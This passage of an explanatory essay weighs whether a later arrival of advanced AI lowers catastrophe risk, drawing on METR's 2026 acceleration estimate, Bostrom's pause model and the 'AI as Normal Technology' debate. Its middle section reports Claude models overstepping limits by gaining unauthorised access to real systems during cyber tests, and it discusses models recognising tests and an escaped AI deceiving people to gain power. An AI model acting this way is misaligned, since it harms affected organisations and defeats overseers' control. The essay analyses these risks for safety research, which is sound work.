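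The dates had already begun to move earlier by then. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind the scenario, gives unexpectedly fast progress in coding as the main reason. Kokotajlo and Lifland now thought the length of task AI could complete was doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than the five and a half they had previously assumed. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed them to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

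### METR's estimate and its critics

The largest change came in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff studied internal performance data, staffing and computing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the reason. They tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

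The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. METR's staff disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

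Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months earlier than in the original scenario. Less than three months before, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Press coverage also reversed, and Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts saying that superintelligence might arrive as soon as the next year.

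Not everyone accepts that AI caused most of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, estimated how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double overall progress without extra training compute. AI improves through both better algorithms and more training compute, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra settled on about ten because ideas get harder to find as research advances. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had put the speed-up of their own work at about 12 times.

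In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) finds such numbers implausible. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but then calculated that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, which he thinks implies a speed-up of only about 1.3. That comparison is probably too harsh, since OpenAI asked researchers to compare the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI. But it still suggests that the figure of 12 is inflated.

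Tadepalli's other explanation is computing power for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but he argues that it did not rule out experiment compute. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. In one model he cites, doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. He also points to Google DeepMind, which caught up with its rivals' public models during 2026 although its reported gains from automating research looked smaller than Anthropic's.

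Tadepalli argues that even if METR is right about Anthropic, its evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. It doesn't show whether a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything else. People with long timelines often expect a bottleneck at that step, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, and METR did not study it. This argument uses the distinction between start date and takeoff speed against the people who usually rely on it. If they said in January that a late start was no evidence of a slow takeoff, they cannot assume in November that an early start guarantees a fast one.

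METR's findings do have some bearing on takeoff, though. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats them as strong evidence for shorter timelines and moderate evidence for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He divides the feedback loop into three links:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** This link now looks much stronger to him, because roughly two years' worth of ordinary progress in AI capability seems to have produced far more useful labour than he expected.
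- **From more labour to more research effort.** He has changed his mind only slightly here. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of computing bottlenecks. But a shortage of chips could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
- **From more effort to better AI.** He thinks this is a little stronger than before, since some of the acceleration seems to have come from progress simply becoming easier.

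Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way" and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also does not fully share the Project's forecast. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the default.

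### From January to November 2026

Consider someone who read in January 2026 that the dates had slipped and worried less as a result. If that reader used the numbers from the earlier example, the feedback model fell from 50% to 27%, and the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 18%. (Those numbers were generous to the relaxed reader, since the forecasters had never been so sure of an early date and 2027 had not even begun.)

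METR's estimate then surprised supporters of the feedback model, but an unexpected result can still be evidence for a model if it was even less likely under the rival. Suppose a report like METR's had a 4% chance under the feedback model and a 1% chance under its rival. The odds in favor of the feedback model rise fourfold, its probability goes to 60%, and the risk becomes 28%, slightly higher than before the reader lowered it in January. If Tadepalli's objections persuade the reader that such a report was only twice as likely under the feedback model, its probability goes to 43% and the risk to about 23%. Either way, the reader should reverse most or all of January's reduction in the risk estimate.

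METR measured the speed of research, which is not evidence about whether AI can be controlled. By the same standard, the news in January was no reason to relax about control. The standard also applies to people who dismissed the slow year and then treated METR's report as proof of disaster. Tadepalli calls the way people changed their minds "suspiciously asymmetric".

Some of the swing reflects avoidable mistakes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that anyone who made a major revision because of METR's report must have got the earlier estimate wrong, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could have fitted a single jump followed by the old rate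 of progress, and that the unreleased models ruled this out. A reader without access to the unreleased models could reasonably have been less sure in January, but that uncertainty was a reason to keep a wide range of dates open, including early ones.

METR assessed the danger separately from the pace of progress. On the day it published the estimate that progress had doubled in speed, it also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which METR staff agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July 2026 was low, though they thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

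## How extra years become safety research, and when they do not

The best reason to expect a later arrival to be safer is that researchers would have more time to learn how to control powerful AI. The extra years lower the conditional risk only if someone uses them to work on control, and only if that work can be done before the systems it concerns exist.

### A race between two clocks

Suppose one clock runs until powerful AI arrives and another runs until researchers know how to make it adequately safe. Suppose also that the two are independent and that each waiting time is exponential. This means that an event which has not yet happened is equally likely to happen in the next year however long people have already waited. If AI takes 10 years on average and safety takes 20, their yearly rates are $\lambda_A = 1/10$ and $\lambda_S = 1/20$, and the probability that AI comes first is

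$$P(\text{AI first}) = \int_0^\infty \lambda_A e^{-\lambda_A t}\, e^{-\lambda_S t}\, dt = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \lambda_S} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The integral adds up, over every possible date $t$, the probability that AI arrives then multiplied by the probability that safety is not yet ready. AI is always twice as likely as safety to arrive next, so it arrives first two times out of three.

Suppose AI development slows down and takes 20 years on average. If safety research continues at its old pace, the chance that AI comes first drops to one half. But safety researchers may need advanced systems to study, in which case the slowdown delays their work too. If that work also takes twice as long, the chance goes back to two thirds.

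| Average wait for AI | Average wait for safety | Chance that AI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 years | 67% |
| 20 years | 20 years (safety keeps its pace) | 50% |
| 20 years | 30 years (safety slows somewhat) | 60% |
| 20 years | 40 years (safety slows equally) | 67% |

To turn these chances into risks, suppose that AI has a 30% chance of causing catastrophe if it arrives before safety is ready, and none if it arrives afterwards. The conditional risk is then 20% without a slowdown. It falls to 15% if only AI slows down. If safety slows equally, the delay postpones the risk but leaves it at 20%.

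AI can also be late by chance, even if the forecast of the average wait was right. Suppose the average wait for AI really is 10 years, and after 10 years neither AI nor safety has arrived. The chance that AI comes first is still two thirds, because with exponential waiting times, the chance of arrival in the next year does not depend on how many years have already passed. This is the least realistic feature of the model, since research usually accumulates, but it does describe a field in which ten years of work have produced no progress.

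A more detailed simulation adds dates to Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, using a 2022 survey of people who follow AI risk. Their median date for solving alignment was 2060, a few years after their median date for an AI catastrophe, which was between 2054 and 2057. But individual answers varied widely, and about a fifth of respondents expected alignment to be solved before a catastrophe. The simulation therefore runs thousands of times with dates drawn from the survey. It also includes other disasters that could happen first, such as a pandemic or a permanent global tyranny. The estimated risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control is 6.7%, compared with 9.8% when the dates are left out.

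Some of that fall in risk comes from runs in which AI causes no catastrophe only because another disaster happens first. The effect of a later arrival is also modest. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, and the simulation's creator estimates, without much confidence, that each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future with AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes a gain of one percentage point a year, about ten times as much. Neither figure is based on measurements of how quickly research makes AI safer.

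The simulation treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the danger of losing control, and assumes the discovery depends on time, not on money or expertise. Only one survey respondent expected researchers to solve alignment before anyone invented the AI in question. In the simulation, when researchers solve alignment in time to prevent a catastrophe, they usually do so after the AI has been invented.

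### Bostrom's two phases

Those years are central to Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, which divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI exists. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between building AGI and deploying it on a large scale.

During Phase 1, before AGI exists, researchers can study weaker systems, develop theory and invent techniques they hope will carry over. They can test only so much because they do not know which algorithms and architecture AGI will use, and Bostrom expects moderate progress. In Phase 2 they have the system itself, so they can run it under tight restrictions, look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress then slows because researchers try the most promising ideas first.

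He then assumes a rate of progress for each stage:

| Stage | Length | Assumed cut in risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: before AGI exists | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Phase 2a: first work on the real system | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Phase 2b: fast progress continues | 1 year | 25% |
| Phase 2c: the easier problems run out | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Phase 2d: slow fundamental research | No limit | 2% |

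Each cut is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10% cut takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. If $p_0$ is the risk of launching AGI today, and stage $k$ lasts $\Delta t_k$ years with a yearly cut of $g_k$, the risk at launch is

$$p = p_0 \prod_k (1-g_k)^{\Delta t_k}.$$

If the starting risk is 20% and Phase 1 lasts five years, cutting the remaining risk by 5% a year, the risk is 15.5% when AGI becomes available. Phase 2a lowers it to 10.8% in less than four months, and Phase 2b lowers it to 8.1% over a year. In the next five years, with the cut back at 5% a year, the risk falls only to 6.3%.

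At these rates, one month in Phase 2a cuts the risk by about 9.5%, nearly twice as much as a year of Phase 1 at the slower rate and about as much as a year at the faster rate. Phases 2a and 2b together last less than 16 months but cut the risk by as much as 12 or 13 years of Phase 1 at the slower rate.

This matters for late arrival because a delay in inventing AGI lengthens Phase 1 but not Phase 2. For the same example, the table compares a ten-year delay with a 1.3-year pause, which is long enough to complete Phases 2a and 2b.

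| When AGI becomes available | Risk if developers launch at once | Risk if they pause for 1.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| On time, after 5 years | 15.5% | 8.1% |
| Late, after 15 years | 9.3% | 4.8% |

The ten-year delay reduces the conditional risk here by 40%. But developers who got AGI on time and paused for 16 months before launching would launch more safely than those who got it ten years late and launched immediately.

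All of this depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate a general pattern and did not estimate them from data. In his simpler models, they range from no progress to a 99% cut in risk each year. Ten extra years of Phase 1 work would reduce the risk by less than a tenth if the work cut it by 1% a year, and by almost two thirds at 10% a year.

The safety windfall from having the system to study is also uncertain. The system might behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests, and researchers would then learn less from it than they thought. Competition could also cut the pause short. Bostrom writes that it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is a small number of months. A leader who used all of that lead for safety work might get through Phase 2a but probably not Phase 2b.

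In another version of the model, researchers do not know how dangerous their system is and must test it to find out. They run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% risk therefore passes four times out of five, and one with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them. Even so, when Phase 1 lasts five years and the risk falls by 10% a year, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In one scenario where AGI is available immediately, though, testing shortens the average pause by two years and slightly raises the risk at launch, because developers stop waiting after the system passes. Bostrom adds that tests are worth much less if the people in charge will not change their plans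 in response to the results.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then being ready to pause. He would even shorten Phase 1 in many cases. In the example with a starting risk of 20%, his best plan is to get AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of 10.5%. Waiting the full five years for AGI and then pausing for about nine months would leave a lower risk, 9.4%. Bostrom prefers the riskier plan because he counts only the interests of people alive today. In his model they die at a rate of one in 40 each year until a successful launch, and one in 1,400 afterwards, so many more of them die with each year of waiting. A reader who also cares about future generations can accept his account of how the risk falls and still want to wait much longer.

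### Research that needs an early start

Even if months with the real system are worth more than years without it, safety researchers may still have reason to start early. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gave reasons for working both early and late. His main argument for working late is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved their part anyway. Later researchers also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later.

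By contrast, he thought that work that makes later research more productive is more valuable the earlier it is done. An hour of early recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of later research. Correcting a field's direction early means that fewer people will have spent years going the wrong way. On this view, the early years of a long wait are for building a field and deciding what it should work on, and most of the technical research should come later.

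The exception is research in which each step depends on the one before. Ord calls this serial depth and compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next, so adding more builders helps only up to a point. He was least sure about this consideration. The examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

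The number of stages that safety research must complete in sequence could matter a lot. Suppose there are four, each taking five years on average, so the total still averages 20 years. If AI is 10 years away on average, each stage has a two-thirds chance of finishing before AI arrives. The chance that all four finish in time is $(2/3)^4$, or about 20%, so AI comes first about 80% of the time.

| What happens | Chance that AI comes first |
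|---|---|
| AI takes 10 years on average | 80% |
| AI takes 20 years, and safety keeps its pace | 59% |
| AI takes 20 years, and two of the four stages slow equally | 72% |
| AI takes 20 years, and all four stages slow equally | 80% |

A slowdown that doesn't affect safety research now lowers catastrophe risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 17 in the simple race. If half the research has to wait for advanced systems, the reduction is only about nine points.

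Finished work also counts in this version. If researchers complete two stages and AI is still 10 years away on average, the chance that AI comes first falls from 80% to 56%. This is the strongest case for starting early, and it shows how a delay could lower the risk even if AI were no slower than people had thought. But a team that believes every year that AI is three years away may never start a ten-year project, even if it turns out to have had plenty of time. An unexpected delay is therefore likely to produce less deep research than an expected delay of the same length. That is one reason to follow Ord in planning a portfolio of work for a wide range of dates.

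### Whether old research carries over to new AI

Early research lowers the risk only if it still applies to the AI that eventually arrives. Much of the safety work of the 2000s and early 2010s concerned hypothetical agents with explicitly programmed goals. Language models get their tendencies from training on text and human feedback, so a method for writing down the right goal is of little direct use for them. The more general reasoning from that period about why a capable agent might resist correction remains more relevant because it doesn't depend on how the agent works.

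Some specific techniques have also carried over. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. Developers later used the same approach to train chatbots. It worked for both because it needs only a system that can learn from people's preferences. But a tool for reading the internal workings of one kind of neural network would be more likely to fail on another kind.

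In the earlier example, Bostrom's formula gave a risk on arrival of 9.3% if AGI took 15 years, compared with 15.5% if it took five. Suppose AGI was delayed because existing methods stopped improving and reaching it required a new approach. If only half of the 15 years' safety work applied to the new kind of AI, the risk would be 13.6%. If only a third applied, the risk would be 15.5%, the same as if AGI had arrived after five years through existing methods. Researchers would probably recover some of this loss by studying early versions of the new systems, provided that these appeared well before AGI.

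### How people used the years after 1965

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design still better machines and set off an intelligence explosion. He wrote that this machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. AI took much longer than many of its pioneers had hoped, and for decades hardly anyone worked on how to keep such a machine under control.

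Even by 2022, 57 years after the warning, the field was tiny. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that it had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers that year. By 2025 there were about 1,100:

| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical work, such as policy | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

Technical research doubled in three years, growing about 26% a year. The fivefold increase in non-technical work may be partly due to better counting. Longterm Wiki, which relies on the same analysis for the size of the field, gives lower annual growth rates since 2020, of 21% for technical work and 30% for non-technical work. It puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024, a second-hand figure that excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

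In a growing field, later years add more research than earlier ones. Suppose the number of technical researchers grew 25% a year from 600 in 2025. They would do about 4,900 researcher-years of work in the first five years and about 15,000 in the next five. Delaying AI's arrival from year five to year ten would then quadruple the total amount of research, whereas it would only double the total in a field that stayed the same size. Safety might not improve fourfold, since some of the research would duplicate other work or produce nothing useful.

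History gives less support to the view that delay in itself makes AI safer. AI safety research grew when AI was advancing quickly, not during the long periods when it was behind forecasts. This may be because people pay little attention to a danger that seems remote, or because researchers had few systems worth studying before the 2020s. Most of the delay since Good's warning produced very little safety research, and a future delay would produce much more only if today's larger field survived it.

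### Safety work and its failures in 2025 and 2026

More researchers do not necessarily make AI safer, and there is no agreed measure of how much their work has lowered the conditional risk. Anthropic's published judgments about its own models are among the few that can be followed over time. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to 15 July, raised the rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", though the company thought the evidence could still support the older rating. The rating rose while more people were working on AI safety than ever before, but both ratings are judgments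 rather than measurements, and a change of one step may not mean much.

Researchers have become better at looking for misbehaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. That scan missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

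A search on that scale would have been impossible without capable AI to do the reading, so it is a small example of advanced systems helping with safety work. The incidents were partly the testers' fault. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

In a separate set of tests that went worse, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's general-release safeguards were off, so the result does not show how often ordinary users would see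 such behaviour. But it is relevant to Bostrom's Phase 2, in which researchers make rapid progress by studying a dangerous system under controlled conditions. In 2026, Anthropic and a government institute both sometimes failed to keep conditions controlled, even with systems well short of superintelligence.

In October 2026, three METR staff members reviewed Anthropic's judgment that the risk of catastrophe through misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of July 2026 was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would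 reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief, and its only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The reviewers concluded that the case for low risk could not yet rely on alignment training, but they did not find that the training had failed.

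Later AI arrival can postpone the risk of catastrophe without reducing it. A puppy that is too small to jump the garden fence will stay in the garden longer if it grows slowly, but its owner learns nothing about what it will do when it is big enough to get out. To make a later escape less likely, the owner has to train the dog or build a higher fence.

The risk from an AI system is the product of two factors, $c \times q$, where $c$ is the chance that the system could cause a catastrophe if it tried and nobody stopped it, and $q$ is the chance that it would try and would get past the safeguards. If $c$ is 2% and $q$ is 25%, the risk is 0.5%. If a later system has the same $q$ but a $c$ of 80%, the risk is 20%. Slower AI progress keeps $c$ low for longer, which delays the 20% risk but doesn't reduce it. Safety research that lowered $q$ to 10% would reduce the eventual risk to 8%, whenever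 the more capable system arrived.

On METR's account, then, risk was low in July 2026 mostly because $c$ was low. A low $c$ protects people while it lasts and gives safety researchers time to reduce $q$. But years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that they had succeeded, because weak systems would have produced the same record, aligned or not.

It is also hard to tell how long a low $c$ will last. In June 2026, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions and, in a more open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were not hard enough to find the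 limit of its abilities. Anthropic says its own assessment is limited because models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and because their capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.

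## How slow spread through the economy could protect people

So far, "late" has mostly meant that researchers build a capability later than forecast. AI can also be late because a capability exists but few organisations use it. Suppose people expect AI that can run a hospital's prescribing and purchasing by 2030. If researchers build it on time but the average hospital doesn't adopt it until 2045, the first hospitals to try it will make mistakes that the rest can avoid. Hospitals would have no such experience to learn from if researchers couldn't build it until 2045.

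The argument for low risk based on this kind of learning differs from the one based on safety research because much of the protection comes from people outside AI companies, such as regulators, insurers, courts and cautious managers.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of the argument in April 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they do not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it will transform society over decades. They divide the process into four stages, which Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates with programming:

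| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new AI methods | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Individuals make simple apps with AI |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology | Extreme personalisation |

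Invention can be fast while the other stages are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Organizations are slow to adopt complex models partly because these can fail in ways their developers did not foresee. A tool for detecting sepsis, for example, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each improvement required data from real roads, and developers could not safely expand their trials faster.

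In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it. The long path from laboratory to widespread use therefore gives people many chances to intervene. A system must do well in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with serious ones, so one that takes instructions too literally should fail early. Organisations also learn how to audit and monitor AI and how to recover from its failures. Narayanan and Kapoor call this general ability to cope with the unexpected *resilience*.

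Slow spread can make a system less able to cause a catastrophe ($c$ in the previous section) by limiting what it can reach. Experience from minor uses can also reduce the chance that the system tries to cause one and gets past the safeguards ($q$). Only this second effect lasts after AI has spread everywhere.

None of this shows that a missed forecast about AI capabilities lowers the risk. Interest in the essay surged after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they think neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their argument. Someone who worries less because AGI is late can use that argument only if they also show that AGI will spread slowly once it exists. Arriving late might make it spread faster, because companies can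 now add a new capability almost at once to products with hundreds of millions of users.

They rely on slow spread mostly for their economic forecasts. Their main argument for AI being safe is that people can control it without first solving alignment, and that controlling it does not look especially hard.

### Adaptation buffers

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Adaptation therefore lowers the risk a capability poses once it exists, rather than only postponing that risk. The paper argues that adaptation becomes more important as more developers build advanced AI, because controlling which systems exist and who can use them becomes harder.

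The time available for adaptation may be short. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposes treating the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what criminals or terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Toner points out that building the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that at first requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

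She therefore thinks that trying to keep dangerous models out of everyone's hands forever would be ineffective and oppressive. She imagines a world in which an atomic bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the related point that real nuclear controls were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

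Toner's main example is biological weapons. OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and she concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. Governments could use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and fund vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in biosecurity and offers these measures only as a sketch.

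A late arrival could delay the start of this buffer without making it longer. Suppose the first model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus costs $100 million to build, and small groups can get an equivalent once the cost has fallen to $10,000. If the cost falls tenfold every six months, the buffer lasts two years, whether the first model arrives in 2030 or 2040. A government that needs three years to build its defences, and starts only when the model appears, will be a year too late in either case.

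The delay helps if the slowdown also makes costs fall more slowly. If costs fall only tenfold a year, the buffer lasts four years and the government finishes in time. The delay also helps if the government uses the extra decade for defences that don't depend on the model's details, such as stockpiling masks. Toner also suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the open release of dangerous capabilities and by forecasting them more precisely. In the example, a reliable warning one year ahead would give the government enough time.

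Toner does not guarantee that adaptation will work, and she is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. She also excludes AI takeover from her argument, because people have long dealt with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

### Which catastrophes need wide adoption

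How much protection slow spread gives depends on how many people must be using AI before the harm can happen.

| Route to harm | Who must be using AI | What slow spread does |
|---|---|---|
| The economy depends on AI that fails or that nobody can overrule | Most large firms and public bodies | Lets others learn from the first failures |
| A small group uses AI to make a pathogen or attack a power grid | That group | Helps only until the group gets access |
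| Armed forces or governments hand AI decisions they cannot take back | A few institutions | Helps only if those institutions are slow too |
| A developer's AI builds a successor that escapes control | One company | Does little to prevent the escape, but may limit what the AI can do afterwards |

Slow adoption can even increase the risk from misuse if defenders adopt AI more slowly than attackers, a difference that the average adoption rate doesn't show. If a water company takes ten years to install AI tools that find flaws in its software, while criminals start using similar tools within months, the company is more exposed than if both had moved at the same speed.

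The argument from slow spread is weakest for the fourth route, because the developer is also the user. The company does not have to persuade a hospital, satisfy a medical regulator or retrain anyone outside its own staff. An article in Lawfare criticises regulation that focuses on deployment, because some of the most serious future risks may come from what companies do with AI internally.

Slow spread could still protect people after an AI system escaped human control. To take over, the system would need electricity, chips and a way to act in the physical world. In an economy with few robots, people would still run the power stations and could stop running them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue for watching a system's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, rather than its intelligence. Their critics reply that a sufficiently intelligent system could gain power by persuading,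 paying or deceiving the people who have it.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to the essay from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the *AI 2027* scenario, mainly argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may need long meetings and a large budget to install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anybody. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another of its examples is an update that X, the social network, released to its chatbot Grok, which led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly withdrew Grok and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

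The reply names three groups whose adoption matters most: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models. In a survey the reply cites, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, a serious gap in an argument about catastrophe.

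The AI Futures Project also doubts that learning from the real world must take decades. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slow progress of self-driving cars may show only that current AI needs far more data than people do. If later systems learn from less data, the delay shrinks. The project concedes that factories and robots will change more slowly than offices, but does not expect that obstacle to be insurmountable.

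Narayanan and Kapoor thought the two sides were mostly talking past each other, so they did not answer point by point, but they did object to the adoption figures. Giving people access to a tool does not necessarily change how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Much of doctors' other use was for mundane tasks such as transcribing notes.

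They also explained why they had said so little about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its successor. They do not think it would lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political opposition among these obstacles. They are a good reason to doubt that a breakthrough would automate the whole economy within a year, but a weaker reason to doubt that one company could lose control of one system, since none of them prevents a company from using AI on its own computers.

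The disagreement therefore depends largely on where very capable AI comes from. According to *Lab vs. Life*, *AI 2027* has superintelligence emerging in relative isolation in a research laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from repeated exchanges between research and real use. If they are right, a system can become dangerously capable only through years of use by people who can watch it, but if the AI Futures Project is right, it could become dangerous before most people have any contact with it.

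Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan had made this exception part of his main claim. He wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for instance through self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. METR's later estimate of faster progress at Anthropic makes the exception harder to dismiss, though it does not show that such a discontinuity has occurred.

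### What the two sides agree on

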